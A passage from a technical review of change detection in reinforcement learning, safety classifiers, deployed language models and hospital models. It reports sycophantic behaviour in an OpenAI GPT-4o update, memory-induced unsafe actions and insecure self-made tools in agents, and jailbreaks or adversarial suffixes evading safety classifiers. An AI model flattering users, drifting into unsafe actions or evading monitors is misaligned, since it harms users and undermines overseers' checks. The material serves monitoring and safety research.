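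In tests on ten simulated tasks, DARLING earned more total reward than every competing method. The runs lasted 50,000 episodes and had up to 659 changes on average, so most of them broke the assumption about spacing. It is unclear how much detection contributed. Gerogiannis and colleagues set the probing rate with the formula from their theorem,

α_k = √(kSAH) / (2√T (log T)²)

For the small problem above, with natural logarithms, this gives one probing episode in about 2,600. A full run would contain 20 probing episodes and yield 200 observations across 400 combinations of state, action and step. With the threshold from the experiments, the test cannot raise an alarm until one combination has at least 14 observations, so if the settings are used exactly as stated, they would almost certainly produce no restarts in a problem of this size. The main results compare rewards, not restarts, so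 some of DARLING's lead may come from its base learner.

### Sliding windows and discounting

A passive learner uses no alarms or restarts. It can instead keep only the last w observations (a sliding window) or multiply the weight of old observations by a factor below 1 at every step (discounting). The exponential average from the first section is a form of discounting.

In a rough calculation, a window of w observations gives an error from noise of about 1/√w per round, or T/√w over T rounds. After each change, the window contains outdated data for w rounds, which adds a loss of up to Nw over N changes. The sum T/√w + Nw is smallest at w = (T/(2N))^(2/3), where it is about 1.9 N^(1/3) T^(2/3). For large T, this grows faster than √(NT) because the learner keeps discarding good data during long periods without change. Choosing w also requires an estimate of N.

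Restarting after each detection can produce a higher loss than using a window, even though its loss has a better growth rate. With 100,000 rounds and 10 changes, the window formula gives a loss of about 8,800. With restarts, probing adds 14,100 to the loss when each detection takes 50 probes, and relearning adds about 2,000. On these crude worst-case figures, restarts have a lower loss than the window only if changes are several hundred thousand rounds apart. Larger changes need fewer probes, which would considerably reduce the required spacing.

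### MASTER and its critics

*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) proposed a more general method, MASTER, which converts a standard learner into one that handles change without prior knowledge of the number or size of the changes. MASTER replaces random probing with fresh copies of the learner, which run for periods of many different lengths, scheduled at random. At each moment the copy with the shortest assigned period makes the decision, and the others pause. A fresh copy explores all the actions again, so it can find one that has become better. Short runs find large changes quickly, and longer runs find smaller ones.

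MASTER restarts everything if either of two tests fails. The first fails if a copy's rewards are clearly higher than the earlier estimates allowed, which suggests that some action has improved. The second fails if rewards fall too far below the learner's predictions, which suggests that a familiar action has got worse.

The theoretical case for MASTER is strong. Wei and Luo's regret bound grows as the smaller of √(LT) and Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3), where L is the number of stable periods and Δ is the total amount of change. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can do better, even if it is given L and Δ. The bound covers gradual drift and, unlike DARLING's guarantee, does not require a minimum size of change or a minimum gap between changes. Wei and Luo point out that windows, discounting and restarts at fixed intervals achieve at best L^(1/3) T^(2/3) when L is known. Later work has built on the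 result, including the 2025 paper *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*.

The practical case against it comes from Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither of MASTER's test statistics can exceed 1. The threshold of the first test is at least

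54 (log₂T + 1) ln(T/δ) / √T

where δ is a probability of failure. For 100,000 steps this is about 35 even with δ close to 1, so the test cannot fail. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that T must be at least 1.24 billion. The second test has a third of that threshold and could in principle fail after about 80 million steps, by the same inequality. They also show that the bound on MASTER's regret exceeds T, the largest possible regret, for every horizon up to 4 × 10¹⁴ steps.

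They then ran five-armed bandit simulations of 100,000 steps, repeated 4,000 times. The table gives the average number of alarms when there were about 10 changes. UCB and klUCB are standard bandit algorithms that favour arms whose reward might still turn out to be high.

| Method | Changes of 0.1 to 0.4 in randomly chosen arms | Worst arm becomes best by 0.005 to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| MASTER | 0 | 0 |
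| klUCB with detector and forced exploration | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| klUCB with detector only | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| UCB with detector only | 9.2 | 3.8 |

MASTER performed about as well as a learner that restarted with 5% probability at each step. Forced exploration slightly increased the number of alarms for klUCB, but the versions without it had lower regret. Ordinary exploration was apparently enough to find most of the changes that mattered. These results were averages, whereas forced exploration supports a worst-case guarantee.

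A second objection concerns the proof. In the appendix to *DARLING*, Gerogiannis and colleagues argue that Wei and Luo miscalculate the chance that a fresh copy starts at a given time. The calculation is conditional on the current block of time still running, but when that block ends depends on the random schedule. They doubt that the error is easy to repair, and in their later bandit paper they treat the published proof as invalid.

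That objection looks weaker than the practical one. Whether a block is still running at time t depends on copies that started earlier, and the random draw for a copy starting at t is independent of those. Another condition in the same step does depend on the new copy's first estimate, so the proof may need a repair, though perhaps only a small one. The bound could still be true even if the proof is invalid.

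An operator who used MASTER's published thresholds at ordinary horizons would have no working detector, and the arithmetic behind this is easy to check. A defender of MASTER could argue that the thresholds reflect loose constants in a proof. Lower ones might work well in practice, though without the guarantee. DARLING, whose designers are MASTER's main critics, appears to have a similar problem with its prescribed probing rate at 50,000 episodes.

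### Limiting risk before the learner has adapted

Regret counts a lost reward and a crash as the same kind of loss. Many systems can't tolerate a crash while they wait for a detector to fire and then relearn. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes comparing the adaptation an expected change will require with the adaptation the system can achieve.

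A neural network converts recent experience into a list of numbers that represents the current regime, and a second network forecasts this list ten updates ahead. The distance between the two lists, A, measures the adaptation required. The capacity C comes from training: it is a conservative estimate of the largest shift from which the system returned to safe behaviour within a set time. The system then calculates

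ρ = A/C

and, if ρ exceeds 1, lowers the risk it will accept from any action:

limit = normal limit − λ(ρ − 1)

With a normal limit of 0.30 and λ = 0.1, a forecast shift of 2.5 times the capacity halves the limit to 0.15. If the learner's chosen action is too risky, a filter called a shield replaces it with the least risky acceptable action, or with a conservative fallback if no action is acceptable.

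In a simulation of cars merging onto a motorway, Tomashevskiy reports fewer safety violations, with the improvement mainly just after changes in traffic. The forecasts probably contributed little to this, because the traffic regime had a 50% chance of switching at every step, which made the regime ten steps ahead close to random. The method also cannot react in advance to an unforeseeable change, and past recoveries may not reliably predict recovery from a new kind of shift.

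*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a related system that adds limits based on the current regime and how much of a total safety budget remains. It too had fewer violations than systems with fixed limits or none. But it read the traffic regime directly from the simulator, so the experiment did not test what happens when a detector is late or wrong.

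### A verified fallback

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify with a simple controller that has a proof of safety. A switch hands control to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. This does not require forecasting the regime or measuring how well the learner is doing.

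If a car approaches an obstacle at 20 m/s and its fallback brakes at a = 5 m/s², it needs v²/2a = 40 metres to stop. The switch checks every 0.1 seconds, and between checks the learned controller could accelerate at up to 2 m/s². By the next check the car could have travelled another 2.0 metres and reached 20.2 m/s, from which it needs 40.8 metres to stop. The fallback must therefore take over 42.8 metres from the obstacle, however sensible the learned controller's plan looks.

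This removes the detection delay for any change that affects only the learned controller's decisions. It does not help if the change also affects the fallback. On a wet road that halves the braking force, a car that switched at 42.8 metres could still be travelling at 14 m/s when it reached the obstacle. The designer can assume the road is always wet and switch at 83.6 metres, which makes the car switch earlier than necessary in dry weather, or use a detector to choose between the two distances, in which case safety depends on the detector's delay. Starting with the longer distance and shortening it only after good evidence of a dry road makes a late detection less dangerous.

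The switch also needs reliable measurements. If the distance sensor reads 50 metres too high, the fallback takes over too late, so the sensor needs its own fault detection. The switch should also require an extra margin before it returns control to the learner, because otherwise the two controllers could alternate rapidly at the boundary.

### Several learners at once

When several agents learn together, each one's behaviour is part of the others' operating regime. Suppose two radios earn a reward whenever they choose the same one of two channels, and both have settled on channel 1. A false alarm makes the first radio restart and choose at random. The second radio's success rate drops from 100% to 50%, and its detector correctly reports a change. The second radio should still keep using channel 1 rather than restart, so that the first can quickly learn to match it again. If both restart,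 neither has a stable partner to learn from.

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested detectors on two agents with a shared reward. A "speaker" saw a target's colour and sent a message, which a "listener" used to move towards the target. Halfway through 40,000 episodes, the researchers changed either the colours or the target that earned the reward.

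Their detector, Patterns of Past Rewards, first averages the reward over eight episodes. It then measures how much this average R̄ fluctuates:

V_e = β(R̄_e − R̄_{e−1})² + (1 − β)V_{e−1}

Finally, it runs a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the 10 latest values of V with a sample of earlier ones. The table gives averages over three runs in which the rewarded target changed.

| Input to the test | Episodes from change to first alarm | Alarms before the change | Further alarms after the first |
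|---|---|---|---|
| Fluctuation V | 251 | 11 | 11 |
| Averaged reward | 104 | 298 | 286 |
| Unprocessed reward | 18,424, in the one run with an alarm | 0 | 0 |

The averaged reward raised 298 early alarms, one every 67 episodes. At that rate, chance alone would usually produce an alarm within 104 episodes of the change, so its detection may only appear to be the fastest. The early alarms are probably due to correlation, because consecutive eight-episode averages share seven of their eight values, while the test assumes independent observations. With the unprocessed reward, the test is too insensitive. It has only 10 recent values and a strict significance level, so the gap D has to exceed 0.92, which requires the old and new rewards to hardly overlap.

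V's results are better than chance. Its early alarms came about every 1,900 episodes, so a false alarm would fall within 251 episodes of the change only about 13% of the time. The delays were similar when the colours changed. But V produced about as many alarms after the change as before it, so an operator who didn't know when the change happened could not have told which alarm marked it.

Some of the early alarms may have been correct, because both agents were learning throughout and each one's regime kept changing even before the researchers intervened. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva did not test a sudden change in one agent's behaviour, which would have shown whether the detector could distinguish a partner's learning from a change in the task. A designer who controls all the agents could make that distinction easier by having them announce their restarts and probing periods. With that information,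 the second radio could stay on channel 1.

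## Changes around and inside deployed language models

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It usually runs on a provider's servers, and users send it requests through an interface. The provider can replace the model, or the software that serves it, without telling them. The operating regime also changes when people bring new kinds of requests, when someone edits the documents or tools the model works with, and when the system builds up a memory of earlier tasks.

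| What changes | What the user can observe | What the provider can observe | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model, and for what | Their own requests | The mix of requests across all users | One conversation at a time |
| Documents and tools | The change itself, if they maintain them | Only what appears in requests | The current version, usually without the old one |
| The model or its serving software | Different answers | Every planned change, but not an unknown fault | No record of how it used to answer |
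| Stored memory | The notes, if the product displays them | The notes, if it stores them | The notes retrieved for this request |

A developer can have evidence that a model's use has changed without acting on it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was less common a year earlier and had not been a primary focus. A flattering answer can do more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a job than to someone checking a recipe, so the same model can become more dangerous as its uses change.

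### Monitoring safety classifiers

Many services run a safety classifier alongside the main model to score each prompt for harm. New users and new phrasings change the classifier's inputs, and correct labels rarely arrive in real time. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) checked whether a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the scores could detect such changes.

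Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests, prompts in Singlish, or published jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200. There were 800 test conditions, which combined four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window lengths and 20 random seeds.

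The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800. Leong counts 694 of them (86.8%) as "control-validated" detections, meaning the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change produced none. The other 106 were false alarms. With the shorter window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts, but it varied a lot between combinations.

| Average delay in prompts | Paraphrases | Singlish | Suffixes optimised to fool a classifier |
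|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 25 |
| Llama Guard | 70 | 94 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 28 |

Leong warns that these results measure changes in the classifiers' scores, not losses in accuracy. Even a perfect classifier's scores would have changed, because the streams went from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. The monitor also detected a shift in a condition that was meant to hide harmful passages inside long texts. The software had cut every text to 1,000 characters, so the classifiers scored only harmless padding in 200 of the 300 texts.

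False-alarm rates ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% per stream of 500 harmless prompts. At those rates, a service handling a million prompts a day would get roughly 40 to 190 false alarms daily. When Leong made the traffic more varied by adding harmless code, creative writing and general conversation, one classifier's rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold using the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

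The monitor was also weak against small, lasting changes. In a simulation, it detected a change only when at least 20% of the traffic shifted, while CUSUM detected a shift in 4% of it after about 930 prompts. Whether CUSUM would be usable in practice is unclear, because two runs on varied harmless traffic gave false-alarm rates of nearly 100% and 6.6%, and Leong could not reconcile them. People who craft inputs to evade a classifier may also keep its scores looking normal, so a monitor that uses only those scores can miss these inputs.

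### A recalibration that failed silently

After an alarm, Leong's system tried to recalibrate the classifier without new labels. It used conformal prediction, which gives each prompt a set of plausible labels that can contain "harmless", "harmful", both or neither. The system abstained unless the set contained exactly one label. It chose the cut-off for including a label so that coverage, the percentage of sets that contain the correct label, was about 90% on labelled calibration prompts.

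The recalibration applies importance weighting to the calibration prompts. To estimate the weights, Leong trained a simple model to tell old prompts from new ones using the classifier's embeddings. For three of the four classifiers, the model separated them perfectly, which was easy because each embedding contains between 768 and 4,096 numbers and there were only 300 calibration prompts. Every calibration prompt then looked certain to be old and received the minimum weight of 0.1. Weighting all the prompts equally is almost the same as not weighting them, so the recalibration had little effect.

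The software reported no error, and a standard check gave a reassuring result. Statisticians often judge such weights by the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²

which is low when a few records dominate. For 300 weights of 0.1 it is 30²/3 = 300, the highest possible value.

Leong repaired the method by first compressing each embedding to 32 numbers with principal component analysis. On published jailbreaks, this raised Llama Guard's coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% and ShieldGemma's from 69.0% to 89.5%. The method failed again for ShieldGemma with 64 numbers, and for both models with 128. Leong did not measure the gain in coverage on other shifts.

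The higher coverage may also come with more abstentions, because the system abstains by giving both labels, and that set always contains the correct one. Leong did not measure how often the system abstained. The calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, which is a much bigger change than the covariate shift that this kind of weighting can correct.

A general-purpose model used as a safety monitor can also fail silently. Leong limited three reasoning models to 16 tokens per reply. These models generate hidden working before they answer, and the working used up the limit, so none returned a valid score in 100 attempts. If the surrounding software records an empty reply as a default score, the monitor keeps reporting that default, like a sensor stuck at a normal reading.

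### Is the interface still serving the same model?

A user who suspects that a provider has changed the model can compare the model's answers with a reference sample. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a two-sample problem and used maximum mean discrepancy, with a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compressing the model's weights or watermarking its output. In summer 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 commercial interfaces to Meta's Llama models as different from the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

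Repeating such an audit every hour is more expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, put the cost at $146 a year per model and proposed a method that costs 14 cents. It sends the single letter "x", asks for one token back, and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These fluctuate even when nothing has changed, partly because other users' requests share the hardware. The test therefore averages them over repeated requests:

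S = average over tokens of |ā₁ − ā₂|

where ā₁ and ā₂ are a token's average log probabilities in the two periods. Shuffling the requests between periods gives the p-value. On a benchmark of small modifications, this method scored 0.915 and model equality testing 0.670, where 0.5 is chance. It could detect a single step of further training.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 interfaces hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, about 0.86 per interface per year. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. No provider confirmed a specific change; two did not reply and two declined to give details. One alarm probably reflected only a change in how the interface converted tokens into text, since the probabilities stayed the same.

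Only 23% of the interfaces they could reach on a large marketplace returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore designed a test that needs only the output. It relies on prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. If their internal scores differ by d, the model picks the higher one over the other with probability

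1/(1 + e^(−d/T))

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. Suppose the two are exactly tied, and an update separates them by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability moves from 50% to 50.25%, which would take a huge sample to detect. At 0.001 it moves to 99.995%, so a token that used to appear half the time almost vanishes. A prompt with a clear favourite would give the same answer before and after.

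A simple way to find such prompts is to send many short ones three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that get more than one answer. They turned up on 78% of 131 interfaces. Over 23 days of daily checks on 53 interfaces, the method identified eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the provider's public changelog, which recorded that requests for one Mistral model now went to a newer, larger one.

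*API-TAIL* (2026) warns that an auditor who relies on a single reference deployment will confuse legitimate serving choices with substitution. The reference can also go out of date. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) ran an identical test of Google's Gemini 3 Flash on four dates about two weeks apart, and the model's accuracy at low reasoning effort ranged from 71% to 87%. An auditor using last month's reference could wrongly accuse an honest reseller, so it is safer to collect the reference and reseller samples on the same day.

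A dishonest reseller might substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tests for this with bets like those in e-detectors. When 30% of requests went to another model, the test needed about 28 queries on average to detect a different-sized model from the same family and about 68 to detect a distinct model. When only the temperature differed, it raised an alarm within 200 queries in about 1% of runs. Passing an audit is therefore weak evidence that a reseller is honest. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used model equality testing on unofficial resellers, cautions that a pass applies only to the samples tested.

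### Three incidents at the providers

Providers have far better access than outside auditors, but they can also miss a change. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), attributes this to bugs, one of which affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with more impact from 29 August. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults: requests sent to the wrong servers, a server misconfiguration that corrupted output, and a compiler error that affected the choice of tokens. In the worst hour, the routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

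According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, internal checks did not catch the faults right away, and Anthropic identified them only after many user reports. In the log, Anthropic thanks users for helping to isolate the bugs. The bugs were hard to isolate because their symptoms differed between models and hardware platforms.

Outside monitoring might not have done better. The test based on tied tokens sends 15 queries per check. If a fault affects 1% of requests at random, there is an 86% chance that it affects none of the 15. Even if it affects 16% of requests, it would change only two or three answers on average, probably too few to pass the test's threshold for a lasting change.

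OpenAI's problem earlier that year was different because the company had changed the model on purpose. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI lacked a test for this harm, and a change detector would not have helped because everyone involved already knew about the update.

A new version of an OpenAI model did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and trial results and released it. Over the following weekend, early usage and internal signals made the flattery clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version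 on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The trial was a poor check partly because one of its measures was users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also added to the update's training signal. If training teaches a model to please users at the expense of good advice, their ratings will improve. Monitoring Tent by its confidence has the same weakness. The expert testers' impressions were more useful because they did not depend on user ratings.

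In spring 2026 Anthropic had another episode, this time in Claude Code, an application in which the model writes software. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes:

- From 4 March to 7 April, the application asked the model for less reasoning by default.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.
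- From 16 to 20 April, a new instruction told the model to write more briefly, which made its code worse.

The interface that other developers use was unaffected, so the audits above would have found nothing. Anthropic's evaluations and its staff's own use did not reproduce the problems at first. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff were using different versions of the application from the public. Users' reports again led to the causes. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the model had moved from researching a problem before editing code to editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but the analysis shows that users who keep logs can detect a change in behaviour without access to the model.

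A broader set of evaluations later showed that the instruction to be brief had lowered one score by 3%. Drops this small are hard to detect. A company would need nearly 3,800 independent tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 67%, with a 5% false-alarm rate. Running both versions on the same tasks would reduce that number.

The deleted reasoning also illustrates how little a model can observe about its own condition. Claude kept working, increasingly without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed the forgetfulness and repetition because they remembered the rest of the session.

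### Agents that change through their own memory

An agent is a language model that takes actions with tools, often over many steps. Many agents save notes from one task and retrieve them in later ones, so their behaviour can change after deployment even when nobody has updated the model.

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied whether ordinary notes kept in memory make agents less safe when no attacker is involved. They ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from an Enron employee as the energy company approached collapse. Unsafe responses accumulated with memory, but also without it, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. Counting failures over time therefore does not show whether the notes made the agent less safe.

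To separate the two causes, they saved copies of the agent's memory at different stages and gave each copy the same requests, without letting it store anything new. They also ran every request with no memory. A violation counted as memory-induced only if the response was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and the unsafe content could be traced to a stored note.

The rate of such violations tended to rise as memory grew, both in office assistants and in agents that operate a computer. In one example, an agent summarised two employees' severance payments as a range of £15,000 to £25,000. When a third employee asked what to expect, it promised £20,000. Changing the order in which notes arrived made little difference, so the cause was mainly their content. Many of the test requests had already caused trouble in a pilot run, so the rates do not measure how often this happens in normal use.

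The agent retrieves its notes before it answers, so a monitor can check them first. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' monitor caught 97.0% and 98.4% of memory-induced violations on requests held back for testing. Those figures don't measure how many safe requests it would also flag, which matters if it blocks the requests it flags.

Memory can also change actions that users seldom inspect. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored irrelevant personal preferences in agents' memory and then gave the agents professional tasks. For example, a note that the user skims novels could lead an agent to choose "quick" instead of "comprehensive" checks before merging a large product catalogue. Across eight models, such notes changed 38% to 83% of the critical settings to worse values, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral notes. These are worst cases, because Dabas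 and colleagues refined the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible. When they swapped notes between scenarios to remove shared vocabulary, the effect fell by 15% for one model and 59% for another.

Some agents also modify their own tools or procedures. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that this could weaken safety training and lead agents to create and reuse insecure tools, even in agents built on leading models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes one way this can happen. The agent stores interactions that received good feedback and imitates them in similar situations, so it may keep repeating a response that pleased someone once. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tested agents with misleading memories and biased feedback and found fixed safety instructions insufficient.

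Al-Tawaha and colleagues' design could also help an operator find the cause of a change. Suppose the operator runs the same requests every week, with and without memory, and repeats each one enough times to average out randomness. If the answers change in both cases, the provider has probably altered the model or its software. If they change only with memory, the stored notes are the more likely cause, and the operator can restore an earlier copy of them. The tests would not detect that people have begun to use the agent for something new, because the test requests stay the same.

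## How human oversight can supply the change signal

People can supply a change signal when they have information the system does not receive. They can find out whether an answer was right, they may know about an upcoming software upgrade, and they can check a different instrument or talk to a patient. This information is most valuable for pure concept shift, which no calculation on the system's inputs can reveal. In the language-model incidents of 2025, users and expert testers noticed problems that the companies' measurements had missed.

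### What an audit costs

In an audit, a qualified person works out the correct answer for a random sample of recent cases and compares it with the system's. Suppose a model's error rate is normally 5%, and its operator wants to detect a rise to 10% with one false alarm per 10,000 labels. Each label provides, on average, this much evidence of the rise:

I = 0.10 ln(0.10/0.05) + 0.90 ln(0.90/0.95) = 0.02065

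The standard delay formula, ln γ / I, then gives 9.21/0.02065, or about 446 labels. At 20 audits a day, detection takes 22 days, and a false alarm occurs about every 500 days. This formula overestimates the delay, and the closer approximation gives roughly 200 labels, or 10 days. Smaller changes take many more labels to detect. By the standard formula, a rise from 5% to 7% takes about 2,450 labels, or four months.

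The best number of audits depends on the cost of a mistake. If the model makes 1,000 predictions a day, the rise to 10% causes 50 extra mistakes a day, or about 1,115 before the alarm. If a label costs $10, 20 audits a day cost $73,000 a year. As with probing, the total cost is lowest when the audits and the delay cost the same. With one such change a year, 20 audits a day is therefore the best number if each mistake costs about $65. If mistakes cost four times as much, the best number doubles to 40.

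Auditors' mistakes also increase the number of labels needed to detect a change. If auditors misjudge 5% of cases at random, a rise in the true error rate from 5% to 10% is measured as a rise from 9.5% to 14%, which takes about 880 labels to detect. Auditors who see the model's answer first may tend to agree with it. If they accept half of its mistakes, the same rise is measured as 2.5% to 5%, which takes about 920 labels to detect. Auditors should therefore record their own answer before they see the model's.

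Human reviewers need a fixed definition of a correct answer. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two US emergency departments in 2023. The model raised an alert in 7,183 of them, and 31% of those patients had sepsis at some point in the visit. Counting only sepsis within six hours lowered the figure to 7.6%. A hospital that switched from the first definition to the second would see the share of correct alerts fall sharply, even if the model had not changed.

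Audits cannot always make labels available sooner. A specialist can label a scan today, but nobody can label a two-year loan until the borrower has had time to repay it.

### Auditing the cases most likely to be wrong

Targeted sampling can shorten the delay considerably. Suppose a model has an overall error rate of 5%, and the fifth of cases on which it is least confident contains four fifths of its errors. The error rate is then 20% in this group and 1.25% among the rest. The table shows how many days it takes to detect a rise in the overall error rate from 5% to 10%, by the simple formula and with tests tuned to the change that occurs.

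| Where the extra errors occur | 20 random audits a day | 20 a day from the uncertain fifth | 10 a day from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same proportions as before | 22 | 4 | 9 |
| Evenly across all cases | 22 | 62 | 18 |
| Only among confident answers | 22 | never | 12 |

Auditing only uncertain answers detects a change fastest if the model keeps failing in familiar ways, but it misses a model that has become confidently wrong. Dividing the audits between confident and uncertain answers is faster than random sampling in all three cases, with the same overall rate of false alarms. Errors among confident answers are normally so rare that a few extra ones are strong evidence of a change.

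When estimating the overall error rate, the operator has to weight the uncertain cases and the rest by their shares of all cases. If uncertain cases make up 20% of the total, and auditors find errors in 40% of them and 2.5% of the rest, the overall rate is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%. If auditors checked equal numbers from each group, a plain average of the audited cases would give about 21%.

### Notice from whoever causes the change

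Many changes result from a person's decision, and that person could announce them. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson and colleagues set out who in a hospital should report which changes. The IT department should flag changes to any system that supplies data to a model. Clinicians should flag new documentation templates that IT may not know about. The committee that governs AI should ask clinical and administrative departments about planned changes in billing codes or treatment, and recheck models when the definition of a disease changes.

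A notice gives the date and likely cause of a change, so the operator needs less evidence from the data. Suppose the operator wants to be 90% sure that the error has risen to 10%. On an ordinary day, the probability of such a change might be 0.1%, and reaching 90% would take about 440 labels. If experience suggests that 30% of major software upgrades harm the model, reaching 90% after an upgrade would take about 150 labels. The notice then saves about two weeks of auditing at 20 cases a day.

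Advance notice also gives people time to prepare. A hospital replacing a scanner can scan some patients on both machines and compare the model's answers. Before a model is used in a new clinical setting, Finlayson and colleagues suggest running it there without showing its output to clinicians.

Notices work only if the person making a change knows that a model depends on it. A laboratory manager who orders a new blood test may never have heard of the model that uses the result. A list of every model's inputs and their owners would help. Notices can also concern harmless changes, such as the new troponin test that caused no detectable shift in Toronto, so they are better used to prompt extra audits than to trigger retraining.

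### Instruments that fail for different reasons

A second instrument is useful to an overseer only to the extent that it doesn't share the first one's faults. Suppose two instruments each give wrong readings on 1% of days. If their faults are independent, both are wrong on 0.01% of days. If a tenth of the faults affect both at once, both are wrong on about 0.11% of days, eleven times as often. A crude instrument with its own power supply and software can therefore be a better check than a precise one that shares these with the first instrument.

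The same applies to the standard used to judge a model. Epic Systems, which sells the sepsis model that Michigan's hospital used, reported an area under the curve of 76% to 83%. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without, so guessing would give 50%. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes an independent check on almost 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, which found 63%. The researchers used a definition of sepsis closer to that of US public health bodies. They also left out scores from after a clinician had intervened, which give the model credit for what the doctors already knew.

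Independent evidence also has to reach someone who will act on it. Ground control had radar readings that differed from the X-15-3's telemetry, but told the pilot that the aircraft was in good shape.

### The sepsis alerts that nurses reported

Nurses' reports can help detect a change, as they did when Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. Wong and colleagues published weekly counts for 24 hospitals, including Michigan's, that show how the problem developed. The table counts days from each hospital's first case.

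| Week starting on day | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

A simple monitor of the alert share could have detected the change one to two weeks before Michigan's decision. Over the nine weeks through the week of the first case, the share averaged 9.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The following week it was 10.6%, more than three standard deviations higher. The number of alerts was no higher than usual that week, because the fall in patients offset the higher share. This comparison has the benefit of hindsight, and data from a single hospital would have been noisier than the total for 24 hospitals.

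Such a monitor would have shown that something had changed, but not whether the alerts were wrong, which the nurses could judge by looking at the patients. The nurses and the hospital's AI committee also knew about the pandemic from the start, and this was better evidence about the cause than any statistic. But that knowledge doesn't lead to a review of the sepsis model unless reviewing it is someone's job. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that clinicians flag models that a recent unexpected event may have affected, and that committees make reporting easy and tell staff what happened to their reports.

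It is uncertain whether switching off the alerts was right, because Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy during the pandemic. Switching them off probably did only modest harm. Before the pandemic, only 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis, so clinicians had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. If alerts rose by 43% and sepsis cases did not, they would have had to evaluate about twelve. Wong and colleagues add that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short, and that many hospitals' responses to an alert assume a bacterial infection.

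Staff reports are much less useful for detecting missed cases. A false alert interrupts a nurse, but a missing one goes unnoticed until the patient gets worse, and even then staff may not connect it with the model. In the two emergency departments, 3,180 of the 5,433 visits with sepsis produced no alert. An operator who relied on complaints would hear very little about these patients, so audits should include cases in which the system gave no alert.

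### Who may freeze, revert or permit learning

A signal is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it. The possible actions suit different causes and carry different risks.

| Action | When it helps | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to a fallback | The cause is unknown and the fallback is safe | Users lose the system's benefits |
| Freeze learning | A sensor or data feed may be faulty | A frozen model stays wrong if the world has changed |
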